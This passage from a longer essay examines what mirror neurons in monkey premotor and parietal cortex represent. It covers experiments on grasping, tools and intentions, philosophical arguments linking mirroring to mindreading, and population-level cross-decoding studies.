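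Hickok thinks the monkey has simply learned to associate the sound with the action, so there is no need to suppose that the cell understands meaning. That may be how the response arose, but the response could still have content, because on Dretske's theory learning is one way a state acquires content.

### Grasping to eat and grasping to place

None of these experiments varied what the experimenter planned to do after the grasp. *Parietal Lobe* (Fogassi 2005) did, using recordings from the inferior parietal lobule, which connects directly to the premotor cortex. Fogassi and his colleagues first had the monkeys themselves either grasp food and bring it to the mouth or grasp an object and put it into a container, and recorded from 165 neurons that fired during grasping. About two-thirds of these neurons fired more in one condition than in the other, and the difference was already present during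 the grasp.

The monkeys also moved faster when they grasped food to eat it than when they grasped an object to place it, with peak wrist speeds of 68.4 and 62.8 cm/s. To check whether the cells were responding to speed, the researchers put a second container near the monkey's mouth, which raised the peak speed for placing to 74.8 cm/s. A cell that fired more for faster movements should now have fired most for placing. All 18 cells tested kept their original preference, 14 for eating and four for placing. Another 12 cells kept their preferences when a device held the object more or less firmly, which changed how hard the monkey had to pull.

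Forty-one of the parietal cells were mirror neurons, which the researchers also recorded while the monkeys watched the experimenter carry out the same two actions. About three-quarters of these cells fired differently for eating and placing, again before the hand moved to the mouth or the container. The researchers compared execution with observation in 19 cells, and 16 had the same preference in both. The preference remained when food was used for both actions, but the type of object did affect some cells. Of 20 tested cells that fired most for eating, eight fired more when the experimenter placed food than when he placed a solid object.

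For most of these cells, then, *someone is grasping something* cannot be the whole content. But the experiments controlled for speed and force only in the monkey's own actions. Chatzimichail and colleagues point out that people often move differently towards the same object depending on what they will do with it. The cells may therefore have responded to small differences in the experimenter's movement.

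The content could also be a prediction about the next movement, such as *the hand will go to the mouth*, which doesn't attribute an intention to anyone. Hickok suggests that other parts of the brain might represent the goal, and that the parietal cells help the monkey prepare for what usually follows, for instance by opening its mouth. Fogassi's conclusion that these cells allow the monkey to read the experimenter's intention goes well beyond the recordings.

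### Pliers and other tools

Experimenters can also separate a goal from a movement by reversing the movement. In an experiment published in 2008, monkeys learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which close when the fingers close, and with reverse pliers, which close when the fingers open. Neurons in the motor areas that fired when the monkey grasped by hand also fired when it grasped with either tool, even though the two tools required opposite finger movements. Their firing therefore didn't depend on the fingers closing, but it might have depended on the tips of the pliers closing around the food, which happened with both tools. These were motor neurons recorded while the monkey was acting, so the result doesn't show what a mirror neuron represents when the monkey watches someone else.

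In *Responses of mirror neurons in area F5 to hand and tool grasping observation* (2010), Rochat, Caruana and colleagues found that nearly all the mirror neurons that responded to the sight of a hand grasping food also responded to the sight of pliers grasping it, and many responded when the experimenter speared it with a stick. Spearing doesn't involve closing anything around the food, so the three actions don't share a closing movement. Yet the cells fired later and more weakly for the tools than for the hand. The immediate outcome was the same, so the motor goal alone doesn't explain this difference.

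*Mirror neurons responding to observation of actions made with tools* (Ferrari, Rozzi and Fogassi 2005) reports the opposite pattern in other F5 neurons, which fired more when the monkey watched someone use a stick or pliers than when it watched a hand or mouth do something similar. In the 1996 recordings, tools had produced weak responses or none. Becchio attributes at least some of the later responses to extensive training with tools. If that is correct, a cell's responses at one stage of a monkey's life only roughly predict its later responses.

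### Responses that depend on more than the goal

Many mirror neurons fire more for some of the grasps a monkey sees than for others, although a cell whose content was simply *someone is grasping something* might be expected to fire equally for all of them. Eighteen of the mirror neurons that Gallese and colleagues studied responded to the sight of some grips but not others. Whether the hand was left or right strongly affected 12 of the 32 cells that they tested for it, and 30 of 47 cells responded more to movement in one direction. The preference for one direction may have been due to the position of the arm, because a hand that reaches from right to left always has its arm on the right.

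Becchio lists several more factors. Many mirror neurons respond more to an action seen from one viewpoint, such as the front or the side, than from others. Some fire more for actions within the monkey's reach, and others for actions further away. Fewer cells respond to a video than to a live action. Some fire more strongly when the object brings a reward.

A cell whose response depends on viewpoint could still have a goal as its content. On Millikan's theory, a cell could represent grasping even if it missed most grasps that the monkey sees from the side. Missed detections don't explain the effect of reward, though, because the cell responds to the grasp whatever the reward, and the strength of its firing also carries information about the object's value.

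Chatzimichail and colleagues cite later studies in which most mirror neurons responded to movements without an object, though less strongly. Their apparent failure to respond to mimed grasps had been a main reason for rejecting movement as their content. There were already signs of responses without an object in 1996. One cell fired when the experimenter moved food from one hand towards the other, less when he made the same movement without food, and less again when he moved a disc on a long handle.

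A weak response to a mime has at least two explanations. The cell may represent a movement and fire more when an object is present. Or it may represent a grasp and mistake the mime for one, as the frog's neuron does with the pellet on Millikan's account. Recording the cell's firing cannot decide between these explanations. It would help to know whether the monkey then behaves as though the experimenter had taken something, and whether the cell's activity contributes to that behaviour.

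### Why responding to different grasps is not enough

The argument that mirror neurons represent goals often relies on cells that respond the same way to grasps that look different. But a detector that responds the same way to two things need not represent what we find most important about both. An automatic door opens for tall people, short people and people in wheelchairs, all of whom want to go in. Its sensor only detects something moving nearby, so the door also opens for a passer-by or a dog.

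Suppose a cell fires for a precision grip and for a whole-hand grasp, but not for a mime or for food alone. The two grasps share a motor goal, but in both, a hand also touches an object, fingers close around it, and the object is about to leave the tray. If the experimenter's hand accidentally brushed against the food, there would be contact without the goal of grasping. A reach that narrowly missed the food would have that goal but not the outcome. Gallese and colleagues list neither among the actions they tested. The missed reach is especially important because a movement has a goal whether or not it succeeds. When every grasp succeeds, a cell that represents goals will fire at the same times as a cell that represents outcomes.

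Further tests would narrow the choice but not settle it, because each untested kind of action could fall inside or outside the cell's content. With only ten untested kinds, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classifications fit the existing recordings. Most are strange, but we would need a theory of content, not just more recordings, to explain why a strange one is wrong.

In the table below, "excluded" means that a content cannot by itself account for the result, including the strength of the firing, if the cell always fires when what it represents is present and never fires otherwise. "Open" means that the result is compatible with the content or the experiment did not control for it. The rows describe different cells, often from different laboratories, so whatever content remains after combining the exclusions cannot be attributed to mirror neurons in general.

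| Result | Movement | Grip | Motor goal | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires for several observed grips | excluded | excluded | open | open |
| Fires for only one observed grip | open | open | excluded | open |
| Silent for a mimed grasp | excluded | open | open | open |
| Fires weakly for a mimed grasp | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Fires for a hidden grasp but not a hidden mime | excluded | open | open | open |
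| Fires for the sound of an action | open | open | open | open |
| Fires differently for observed eating and placing | open | probably excluded | excluded | open |
| Fires equally for observed eating and placing | open | open | open | excluded |
| Fires when the monkey uses normal or reverse pliers (motor neurons) | excluded for fingers, open for tips | excluded for fingers, open for tips | open | open |
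| Fires for spearing, but less than for a hand grasp | excluded | excluded | excluded | open |
| Fires more from one viewpoint | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Fires more for a rewarded object | excluded | excluded | excluded | open |

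## The argument from mirroring to intentions and beliefs

Suppose that, despite these exclusions, some mirror neurons do represent motor goals. It may then seem a short step to the conclusion that a monkey watching someone take a raisin knows what that person intends. In 1998 the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman linked mirror neurons to *mindreading*, the ability to represent mental states such as intentions, desires and beliefs. Broken into steps, the argument is:

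1. When the monkey grasps something, the cell's firing represents the goal of grasping.
2. When the monkey watches someone else grasp something, the firing has the same content.
3. So the monkey represents the other individual's goal.
4. So the monkey attributes an intention to that individual.

Gallese and Goldman were more cautious than this. Jacob (2008), in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?*, quotes their conjecture that mirror neurons are "a primitive version, or possibly a precursor in phylogeny" of a process behind mindreading. They drew on *simulation theory*, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as models. For example, someone who wants to predict whether a friend will take the train imagines having the friend's beliefs and desires, decides what she would do, and expects the friend to do the same. Mirror neurons looked like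 a simpler, automatic version of this. Seeing a grasp would set off part of the observer's own process for grasping, and her brain could work backwards from the movement to the intention that usually produces it.

### What the cell represents when the monkey acts

The argument starts with the monkey's own actions because their goal seems obvious. The monkey wants the raisin and takes it. But knowing the monkey's goal does not settle what a single cell contributes.

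Suppose a neuron fires whenever the monkey takes a raisin, and that 35 features describe the scene, each either present or absent. The object is food, it is small, the fingers close, the monkey is hungry, and so on. If the cell's content is some combination of these features, there are 2³⁵ − 1 = 34,359,738,367 candidates, one for each way of choosing at least one feature. An experimenter can remove a feature, for instance by replacing the raisin with a small stone. If the cell stops firing, *food* is part of its content; otherwise it is not. Either result rules out about half of the candidates. Ten such tests would leave about 34 million, and 35 would leave one.

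The calculation works only if an experimenter can remove each feature without disturbing the others, but nobody can take away the monkey's goal of grasping the raisin and leave the rest of a normal grasp intact. It also assumes that every content has the form "A and B and C". If contents can also include "or", as in the disjunction problem, there are far more candidates. Real scenes also vary in far more than 35 ways. So recordings from single cells set no definite limit on the contents one could attribute to those cells.

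The same is true of any neuron, including the frog's, so it does not show that mirror neurons have no content. Knowing what a cell does also narrows the candidates, since a cell that helps to shape the hand around an object is unlikely to represent hunger. But several sensible candidates remain. Csibra, in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, describes eating an apple as a hierarchy. Eating requires bringing the apple to the mouth, which requires grasping it, which requires a certain grip, and so on down to individual muscles. Each level is a goal for the level below it, and a cell that fires during the grasp could belong to more than one level.

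### Whether the content stays the same in observation

During action, a motor cell's content may be imperative in Millikan's sense, an order to grasp the raisin that the hand either carries out or doesn't. A monkey that sits still and watches has no use for that order. The cell could still carry the proposition *the raisin is grasped* in both situations, as an instruction in one and a report in the other, much as Ben wants the key to be in the chest and Ana believes that it is. The rest of the brain would then have to treat the firing differently in the two situations, and we would need to know what it does with the firing in each to tell whether the content is the same.

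The two uses might have little to do with each other. Allen (2010), in *Mirror, Mirror in the Brain, What's the Monkey Stand to Gain?*, compares this possibility to the male urethra, a single channel that serves two different functions, reproduction and urination.

Hickok begins by comparing mirror neurons with *canonical neurons*, which are also found in F5 and fire both when the monkey grasps an object and when it merely sees one it could grasp. Most researchers think that the sight of the object gives access to a stock of motor acts, not that these cells recognise the object. Hickok recommends the same default assumption for mirror neurons, so anyone who thinks they do more than link a sight to a motor act has to show how they differ from canonical neurons.

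The obvious way to show this would be to disrupt F5 and see whether the monkey gets worse at recognising actions. When Hickok wrote in 2009, researchers had impaired grasping by disrupting F5, but none had reported a matching loss in perception. Giacomo Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero had argued that such tests are not feasible, because the mirror system occupies both hemispheres and includes parietal areas, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and destroying the whole system would cause deficits too broad to interpret. Hickok replies that if understanding an action depends on the motor system, damage that impairs grasping should impair understanding to a similar degree. This is a good reply to the claim that motor activity is *the* basis of action understanding, but a weaker one to the claim that motor activity makes some contribution, since other mechanisms could hide a small loss.

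Some people with brain damage can no longer use tools correctly but still recognise what others are doing with them, while other patients can use tools but have trouble recognising such actions. Jacob reports that Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza used these cases to argue against a motor basis for recognising actions. But the patients' trouble with tools may not involve mirror neurons, so the cases are stronger evidence against a general motor theory than against a particular role for mirror neurons.

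### Does understanding come before mirroring?

Csibra allows that mirror neurons may reflect another individual's goal, but he thinks the usual account, *direct matching*, gets the order of events wrong. In that account, the observer's motor system first copies the observed movement, and the copy enables the observer to understand it. Csibra proposes that regions outside the motor system interpret the action first, often including its goal, and that the motor system then works out how the observer would achieve the same thing. He compares this with two ways of learning from someone who licks an envelope to seal it. You can lick your own envelope, or you can wet it with a sponge, which copies the goal but not the movement.

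Several results fit his proposal better than direct matching. A monkey could copy a mimed grasp as easily as a real one, yet the mirror neurons in the early recordings did not respond to mimes. After monkeys had spent two months watching people use tools, some of their mirror neurons responded when a person picked up food with a stick. The monkeys had never learned to pick up food this way, and one did not try to use a stick to reach food outside its cage. In a brain-imaging experiment, the human premotor cortex responded as strongly to an impossible finger movement, a little finger bending sideways by 90 degrees, as to a possible one.

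None of this is decisive. Later recordings have found weak responses to mimes, and an ordinary learned association between the stick and the food could explain the tool result without any earlier understanding of the goal. Csibra's stronger argument concerns Fogassi's parietal cells, which responded differently to grasping to eat and grasping to place. If they did so because the experimenter's hand moved slightly differently, they may have copied the movement closely, but the result would not be evidence that the monkey understood his intention. If the movements were the same and the cells' responses depended on the food and the container, the monkey's brain must have used this context before the cells fired, and copying the movement cannot explain the difference. A mixed account is still possible, in which vision supplies a first guess about the goal and the motor system helps to refine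 it, but this would give up the idea that copying comes first.

*The tuning fork model of human social cognition* (Jacob, 2009) describes a mechanism that would fit Csibra's order of events. In theories of motor control, a *forward model* predicts the sensory results of a motor command, and an *inverse model* computes a command that would achieve a given goal. Jacob thinks mirror neurons behave like an inverse model. The observer works out the intention from the context, and the mirror neurons then compute the movements that would carry it out.

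He applies this to a brain-imaging experiment in which people watched a hand grasp a mug, either with no context or on a table that suggested someone was about to have tea or had just finished it. A right frontal area responded more strongly when there was a context. The experimenters concluded that this area helps people understand whether someone intends to drink or to clean up. But the comparison does not rule out that the viewers first recognised the intention from the teapot and the cookies, and that this recognition then increased the activity.

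Monkeys have cells that can do some of this interpreting without any motor role. Some neurons in the superior temporal sulcus, a visual region, fire when the monkey sees a person reach for something while looking at it. They stop if the person looks away, and they never fire when the monkey itself acts.

If Csibra and Jacob are right, a mirror neuron could still represent the experimenter's goal. But it would do so because the monkey's brain had already identified that goal, so mirroring could not explain how the monkey came to understand it.

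### Representing a goal and representing that someone has it

The word "goal" makes the inference from a cell's activity to another individual's mind look easier than it is. Jacob credits Goldman with noticing that "goal" can mean the mug someone reaches for, the act of bringing the mug to the mouth, or the intention to drink. Only the intention is a mental state, so a cell could track a goal in either of the other senses without representing anything about a mind.

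| Possible content | Is it a proposition? | Who acts? | Does it include a mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grasping* | no | not represented | no |
| *The raisin will leave the tray* | yes | not represented | no |
| *Someone is grasping the raisin* | yes | someone unspecified | no |
| *The experimenter is grasping the raisin* | yes | the experimenter | no |
| *The experimenter intends to grasp the raisin* | yes | the experimenter | yes |

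Pacherie and Dokic (2006), in *From mirror neurons to joint actions*, add another test to the error condition. Something belongs to a state's content only if the system can also represent alternatives to it. Mirror neurons fire for actions that are happening now, but they do not represent the actions *as* happening now, because they cannot represent an action as past or future.

The same reasoning makes it doubtful that a mirror neuron represents who is acting. The cell fires both when the monkey grasps the raisin and when the experimenter does, so its firing alone does not distinguish the two. Pacherie and Dokic read Gallese as holding that the cell represents an unspecified agent acting on an object. The psychologists Günther Knoblich and Scott Jordan think it represents only the effect on the object, with no agent. Neither view gives the cell the content *the experimenter is grasping the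 raisin*. The monkey could still behave appropriately, because not everything that matters to an action has to be part of the content that guides it. Someone who sees a ball coming will duck without needing to represent whom it is approaching. Other cells, or differences in firing strength across many cells, might also indicate who is acting.

Jacob proposes that a brain mechanism active in both performing and perceiving a grasp is the neural basis of the concept *grasping*. This would explain why a mirror neuron fires in both cases, just as the word "grasp" occurs in both "I grasp it" and "she grasps it". It would also mean that the neuron's firing carries only a concept, which something else would have to connect with an agent and an object.

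Even a full representation of what someone is trying to achieve need not include their state of mind. Csibra describes an experiment in which 12-month-old infants watched an animated circle repeatedly jump over an obstacle to reach another circle. When the obstacle was gone, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across. This suggests that the jump surprised them because they expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently. But they could have this expectation without representing the circle as wanting anything. Jacob argues that they also couldn't have formed it by copying the movement, because 12-month-olds can't jump over obstacles.

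### From the goal to an intention

Suppose that watching the experimenter does give the monkey a weak, suppressed intention to grasp the raisin. The monkey is then in a state like the experimenter's, but this does not give it a belief about him. Jacob points out that a creature can intend to do something without having the concept of an intention, but it needs that concept to believe that someone else intends to do something. Babies often cry when they hear other babies cry, which does not require thinking that the others are upset.

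The same movement can also fit very different intentions. Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who are sceptical of motor accounts of mindreading, give the example of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005). Both make the same movements to cut into a body with a scalpel, but Jekyll, a surgeon, intends to cure his patient, while Hyde intends to hurt his victim. Even copying the movements perfectly would not tell an observer which intention was behind them.

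Csibra's treatment of goal attribution as a statistical problem makes it possible to say exactly what the movement contributes. By Bayes' theorem,

p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) / p(action)

Here p(goal | action) is the probability of a goal once the observer has seen the action, and p(goal) is its probability beforehand. Dividing the equation for *cure* by the equation for *hurt* removes p(action):

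p(cure | action) / p(hurt | action) = [p(action | cure) / p(action | hurt)] × [p(cure) / p(hurt)]

If both intentions produce this movement equally often, the expression in the first pair of brackets is 1. An observer in a hospital who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of *cure* still has those odds after watching, so her confidence comes entirely from the setting. But suppose a particular grip on the scalpel is twice as likely when someone intends to hurt as when they intend to cure. Seeing that grip would reduce the odds to 500 to 1. The example shows what follows if the movements are identical, but it does not show that they always are.

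After Fogassi's experiment, some supporters of mirror neurons changed their account to say that the cells predict the next act, such as bringing the food to the mouth, and do not simply copy the present one. Jacob objects that an intention causes the movement and comes before it, so a mechanism for identifying intentions would have to work back to the cause rather than predict what happens next. Gallese has replied that predicting outcomes is an important part of identifying intentions. It surely can help, since an observer who expects the food to reach the mouth has good reason to think that the other person means to eat. But that conclusion is a further step, and the prediction can be correct without it.

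Beliefs are even harder to identify through mirroring. Suppose Ana reaches into a chest that is now empty because she thinks the key is still there. Her movement would look much the same if she were looking for a glove. To understand it, an observer needs to know what Ana is looking for and what she saw earlier. An observer who knows that the chest is empty must also set that knowledge aside when judging what Ana believes. Goldman assigns mirroring to simpler tasks that are largely automatic and unconscious, and treats deliberate pretence as a separate, higher-level process.

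### Monkeys and three incompatible claims

Allen turns the dispute into a paradox about monkeys. He lists three propositions that cannot all be true:

1. Understanding the intentional actions of others requires knowing the beliefs and desires that motivated them.
2. Monkeys do not know the beliefs and desires that motivate the actions of others.
3. Monkeys understand the intentional actions of other monkeys.

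The traditional philosophical view of action supports the requirement about beliefs and desires. When Allen wrote, most primatologists agreed that monkeys lack knowledge of beliefs and desires, while many mirror-neuron researchers thought that monkeys understand one another's actions.

One response is to deny that monkeys have this understanding. Allen gives the example of antelopes, which often leap high when running from a predator they have seen. A neuron in a lioness that responds to these leaps also carries information about the antelope's mental state, namely that it has seen her. But a lioness that gives up the chase because the antelope is leaping does just as well as one that gives up because she understands that it has seen her. Unless the two would behave differently in some situation, we have little reason to say that the neuron detects what the antelope has seen.

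The same question applies to F5, and Allen suggests looking for a difference in behaviour. If mirror neurons help monkeys deceive others, for example, monkeys should deceive better with hand movements, for which they have specific mirror neurons, than with calls, for which the match between seeing and doing is looser.

Another reply is that monkeys know more about other minds than the old consensus held. In experiments in Puerto Rico, free-ranging rhesus macaques competing with humans for food seemed to take account of what the humans could see and hear. This is some evidence against the consensus, but a monkey that knows what a rival can see may still not know what the rival believes.

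Allen leans towards giving up the requirement. A person can understand a lot about water without knowing that it contains hydrogen and oxygen, and a monkey might partly understand a grasp by anticipating that the food will end up in the other monkey's hand. He also considers the more radical option of no longer explaining intentional action by abstract beliefs and desires. An intention might instead be a concrete motor plan. An observer whose F5 cells roughly matched the agent's would then be in roughly the same intentional state, and there would be no further beliefs or desires behind the action for her to discover.

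The claim that an intention is just a motor plan is more plausible for grasping a raisin than for the example of Jekyll and Hyde. Jekyll the surgeon and Hyde the sadist could have the same motor plan for cutting into a body, even though Jekyll intends to heal and Hyde intends to hurt. At least some human intentions therefore cannot just be motor plans. Being in the same state as another agent is also different from attributing that state to the agent.

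### Simulation and understanding from the inside

Goldman came to accept that mirroring is not itself mindreading. He argues that it is one of the causes of mindreading, a weaker claim that avoids the charge of confusing a shared state with a belief about someone else. But this does not explain how the observer's own suppressed intention becomes the belief that *she* intends to grasp the mug. Jacob notes the same gap in the train example, because deciding in imagination to take the train is not yet a prediction about the friend. More similarity between the two minds would not fill this gap, because the observer needs a belief about the other mind, with the simulated state as part of its content.

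Goldman thinks the best evidence for mindreading through mirroring comes from emotion and sensation rather than movement. A patient known as NK, who had damage to the insula and the basal ganglia, experienced less disgust than normal, though his anger and fear were unaffected. He was also poor at recognising disgust in faces. In healthy people, the front part of the insula is active both when they smell something disgusting and when they see a disgusted face. If people recognise disgust partly by using their own capacity for it, damage to that capacity should also impair recognition. But a grasp can serve many intentions, while a disgusted face is a fairly specific sign of disgust, so success with faces would not show that the same method works for actions.

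Giacomo Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia defend a more modest position. They accept that an observer can recognise actions without mirroring, but they think mirroring adds an understanding "from the inside", in which she grasps the action as something she could do herself. In one experiment that fits this idea, capoeira dancers and ballet dancers watched films of dance steps, and motor regions of their brains responded more strongly to steps from their own style. In *Mirror neurons 30 years later*, Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues still describe mirroring similarly, as mapping information about others onto the brain areas that serve one's own actions, emotions and sensations.

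On this view, mirroring is only one route to understanding, so infants can attribute goals to circles and patients can recognise tool use without being able to use tools. It is harder to say what the extra understanding from mirroring enables an observer to do. A ballet dancer, for instance, may be better at predicting how another dancer's step will continue. Experimenters could measure this advantage, but she would not learn from it why the other dancer is on stage.

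### Goals in a motor format

Sinigaglia and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill have developed another answer, which separates the content of a state from its *format*. A line on a map and written directions can specify the same route to a station, but one may suit a particular use better than the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that motor states can represent outcomes, such as grasping an object, in a format that suits the control of movement. Intentions represent outcomes in a propositional format, so unlike motor states, they can serve as premises and conclusions when someone reasons about what to do.

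A monkey's motor system could represent the goal of grasping without forming anything like a sentence, and the same motor representation could become active when the monkey watches someone else grasp. This helps with the first steps of the argument from mirroring. But format is a property of the representation rather than of its content, so it does not settle whether the content is a proposition or only the concept *grasping*.

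The proposal also has to explain how intentions and movements come to match. When Ana intends to take the key out of the chest, her motor system has to produce movements that lift the lid and pick up the key. This match can't be a coincidence, but if her intention and her motor representations are in different formats, her motor system cannot simply use the intention as it is. Butterfill and Sinigaglia suggest that motor representations partly determine the contents of intentions. Roughly, a person can intend to do *this*, where a motor representation determines which action "this" is.

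An observer needs a connection in the other direction, from a motor state to a thought about somebody else. She might think *he is going to do that*, where her own motor state determines what "that" refers to. This would be a proposition about another person's action, and mirroring would have contributed to its content. But the motor state would not supply the "he", and the thought would concern only what he is about to do with his hand. If he is picking up the mug to clear the table, she would have to learn that from something else, such as the dirty plates.

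## What populations of mirror neurons show that single cells do not

The argument from mirroring works only if a grasp has the same neural code whether the monkey performs it or sees it. Most single mirror neurons don't provide such a code, but a group of them could, even if no cell in the group responds the same way in both cases. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have looked for a shared code in recordings from monkeys and, most recently, from two people with paralysis. Their main method is *cross-decoding*, in which they train a classifier on activity from one condition and test it on activity from another.

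### Cross-decoding with two cells

Suppose a monkey picks things up with either a pinch or a grab, and then watches a person do the same. Two invented cells fire at these rates:

| Condition and grip | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Sum | Cell 1 − cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, pinch | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Execution, grab | 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| Observation, pinch | 5 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Observation, grab | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

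Cell 1 distinguishes the grips only when the monkey acts, and cell 2 only when it watches, so neither cell is congruent.

A simple classifier trained on execution compares the average patterns for the two grips, (10, 5) and (4, 5). They differ only in cell 1, so the classifier puts all its weight on that cell and sets its threshold at 7, halfway between the two rates. During observation, cell 1 fires at 5 for both grips, so the classifier labels every grip a grab and is right half the time, which is chance. A classifier trained on observation relies on cell 2 and fails on execution, where cell 2 fires at 5 for both grips.

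Yet the two rates sum to 15 for a pinch and 9 for a grab in both conditions, so a threshold of 12 on the sum would classify all four patterns correctly. A classifier trained on both conditions at once could find this direction. Failed cross-decoding therefore shows that the code a classifier learned in one condition doesn't carry over to the other, but the two conditions may still share a different direction.

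But finding a shared direction is weak evidence if the search uses the grip labels from both conditions. In the last column, the difference between the cells is positive for an executed pinch and an observed grab, and negative for the other two patterns. If someone had swapped the observation labels by mistake, they would have found a "shared code" there too, and new trials of the same two grips would not have exposed the error. A better test would choose the direction using some grips and test it on a different one, such as hooking a finger through a ring.

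Cross-decoding can also fail just because observed actions produce weaker responses. *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex* reports that in the most common group of mirror neurons, activity at the moment of the grasp was on average about 3.5 times higher in execution than in observation. A cell might fire at 10 when the monkey pinches and 4 when it grabs, but at only 3 and 1 when it watches those grips. The cell still responds more to the pinch, but a threshold of 7 would label both observed grips as grabs.

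### Shared structure and separate codes

Jiang, Saggar and colleagues (2020), in *Structure in Neural Activity during Observed and Executed Movements*, argue that neural activity during executed and observed movements shares a structure across the population, not in single neurons. They examined how the firing rates of cells in monkeys' motor and premotor cortex rise and fall together, and found similar patterns in a shared *subspace*, a limited set of directions that captured a significant part of the activity during both execution and observation.

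Execution and observation can share a subspace that does not distinguish one movement from another. If many cells start firing when any hand moves and stop when it stops, this common rise and fall will look alike in both conditions, but its content could be just *a movement is under way*. Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, point out that studies which did not separate this common part from the differences between movements have reported more similarity between execution and observation than studies that did.

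The shared part may also concern something other than the movement. In *Shared population-level dynamics in monkey premotor cortex* (2021), monkeys used a joystick to guide a cursor, alone or together with another monkey, or watched the cursor while a partner guided it. Activity in the dorsal premotor cortex was similar in all three tasks, and it distinguished the cursor's directions more accurately than it distinguished the tasks. One would expect this if the cells represented grasps and pushes in a common code, but also if their content were *the cursor is going left*.

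Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails*, applied a stricter test to 177 mirror neurons from area F5 of two monkeys. They used three identical-looking metal discs. One could only be lifted, one only twisted and one only shifted to the right, and a coloured light indicated which disc was in front of the actor. The reward was also constant, so neither the discs' appearance nor the reward could explain a difference in firing between the three actions.

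The researchers divided each action into 12 periods, which gave 2,124 combinations of cell and period. In 458 of these, the cell's firing depended on which action the monkey was watching. A classifier trained on the same cell's firing while the monkey performed the actions could identify the observed action in only 64 of them (14%). A looser criterion, which ignored response strength and required only that the cell have the same most or least preferred action during execution and observation, raised this to 84 (18%). Both figures are higher than a random pairing of motor and visual responses would produce. But by the classifier test, only two cells used a shared code in every period in which they distinguished the observed actions.

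When Pomper and colleagues combined all 177 cells, a classifier trained on observation identified the observed action perfectly when the disc reached its final position. A classifier trained on execution never identified observed actions with more than 50–60% accuracy, where chance was 33%. They count a code as shared only if the second classifier does as well as the first. This is a reasonable test of the claim that the monkey's brain represents an observed action just as if the monkey were performing it, and the population did not meet that standard. But the test is too strict for deciding whether observation and execution have anything in common, because 50–60% is well above chance.

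Their design may also have hidden some overlap. The experimenter stood opposite the monkey, so a disc he shifted to his right moved to the monkey's left, and cells that represented the disc's direction from the monkey's point of view would have failed the test. The monkey also performed the actions in the dark and watched them in the light, so it felt the disc move when it acted and saw the disc move when it watched.

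Zhao and Schieber recorded between 37 and 100 mirror neurons at once in each session, using electrodes implanted in three monkeys. The monkeys reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects, or watched a person do so. For each millisecond, the researchers calculated the three-dimensional subspace in which the average activity patterns for the four objects differed, thus excluding activity common to all four. This subspace kept shifting during both execution and observation trials. In two of the monkeys, the execution subspaces hardly overlapped with the observation subspaces at any point, while the third showed some overlap.

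They then used *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds pairs of directions, one from each condition, along which the activity is most strongly correlated. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect alignment. The three coefficients for execution and observation averaged 0.73, 0.54 and 0.39 while the hand held the object. The coefficients for execution in two different sessions were as high as 0.89, 0.77 and 0.61. Zhao and Schieber conclude that the activity patterns differ between execution and observation, but that the relations among the four movements are partly similar.

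There were only four objects, and by stretching, shearing and rotating, this method can map any four points in three dimensions onto any other four, so long as neither set lies in a plane. Without variation between trials, the alignment at any single instant would therefore be perfect, even if the sphere in one condition were matched with the button in the other. The coefficients may depend largely on how clearly the objects stand out from that variation. Observation trials aligned less well with other observation trials (first coefficient 0.65) than with execution trials, which fits this explanation.

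Separate codes could also help the monkey distinguish its own grasp from someone else's. In the two-cell example, the sum is 15 for a pinch whoever performs it, so it can't indicate who is acting. A population whose patterns differ somewhat between the two grasps could carry that information, even if no single mirror neuron does. That would supply one of the missing parts of the proposition *the experimenter is grasping the raisin*, though the brain would still have to connect the agent with the action.

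### Tracking the hand through a grasp

Chatzimichail and colleagues, who counted only 67 of 240 mirror neurons as congruent, examined in the same study what the whole population carries. Of the 433 premotor neurons they recorded in two monkeys, 285 were mirror neurons and 148 were non-mirror neurons, which responded only when the monkey itself acted. The monkeys had learned one grip for each of four objects: the whole hand for a large sphere, the fingers without the thumb for a cylinder, a hooked index finger for a ring, and the index finger and thumb for a small cube.

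While the monkey watched the experimenter's hand move, a classifier could identify the grip from the monkey's mirror neurons. Its accuracy rose during the movement and was highest near the end. Different cells carried the information at different times. When the researchers left out the 120 cells most selective at one moment, decoding got worse around that moment but not at others. So no fixed group of cells in the population stands for a particular grip throughout the action.

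Cross-decoding worked in both directions from about the middle of the movement until the end of the hold, but it depended on the 67 congruent cells and failed when Chatzimichail and colleagues used 67 randomly chosen incongruent cells instead. After canonical correlation analysis had found matching directions for the two conditions, incongruent cells also supported cross-decoding above chance, though less accurately. They behaved rather like the two invented cells, which don't match but have a usable sum. The researchers tested the directions on held-out trials, but with the same four grips, so the worry about choosing directions with labels from both conditions still applies.

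To study kinematics, they tracked the index finger, thumb and wrist of the monkeys and the experimenter with a motion-capture system. This gave 20 measurements, including positions, velocities and the distance between finger and thumb. They reduced the activity of the population to its seven main patterns of covariation and used these to predict each measurement:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + β₇x₇(t)

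Here y(t) might be the height of the thumb at time t, x₁(t) to x₇(t) are the strengths of the seven neural patterns at that time, and the β values are weights chosen to fit the data. The predictions were accurate enough for a classifier to identify the grip, and kinematics also predicted neural activity. A model fitted to observation also predicted the monkey's own movements from its activity during execution, but a model fitted to execution did not predict the experimenter's movements from activity during observation. Chatzimichail and colleagues suggest that neural activity during execution has components that are absent during observation.

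Non-mirror neurons were related to the monkey's own kinematics about as strongly as mirror neurons were. Premotor cells involved in grasping therefore commonly track the movement of the monkey's own hand. Mirror neurons differ in that they also track the movement of hands other than the monkey's.

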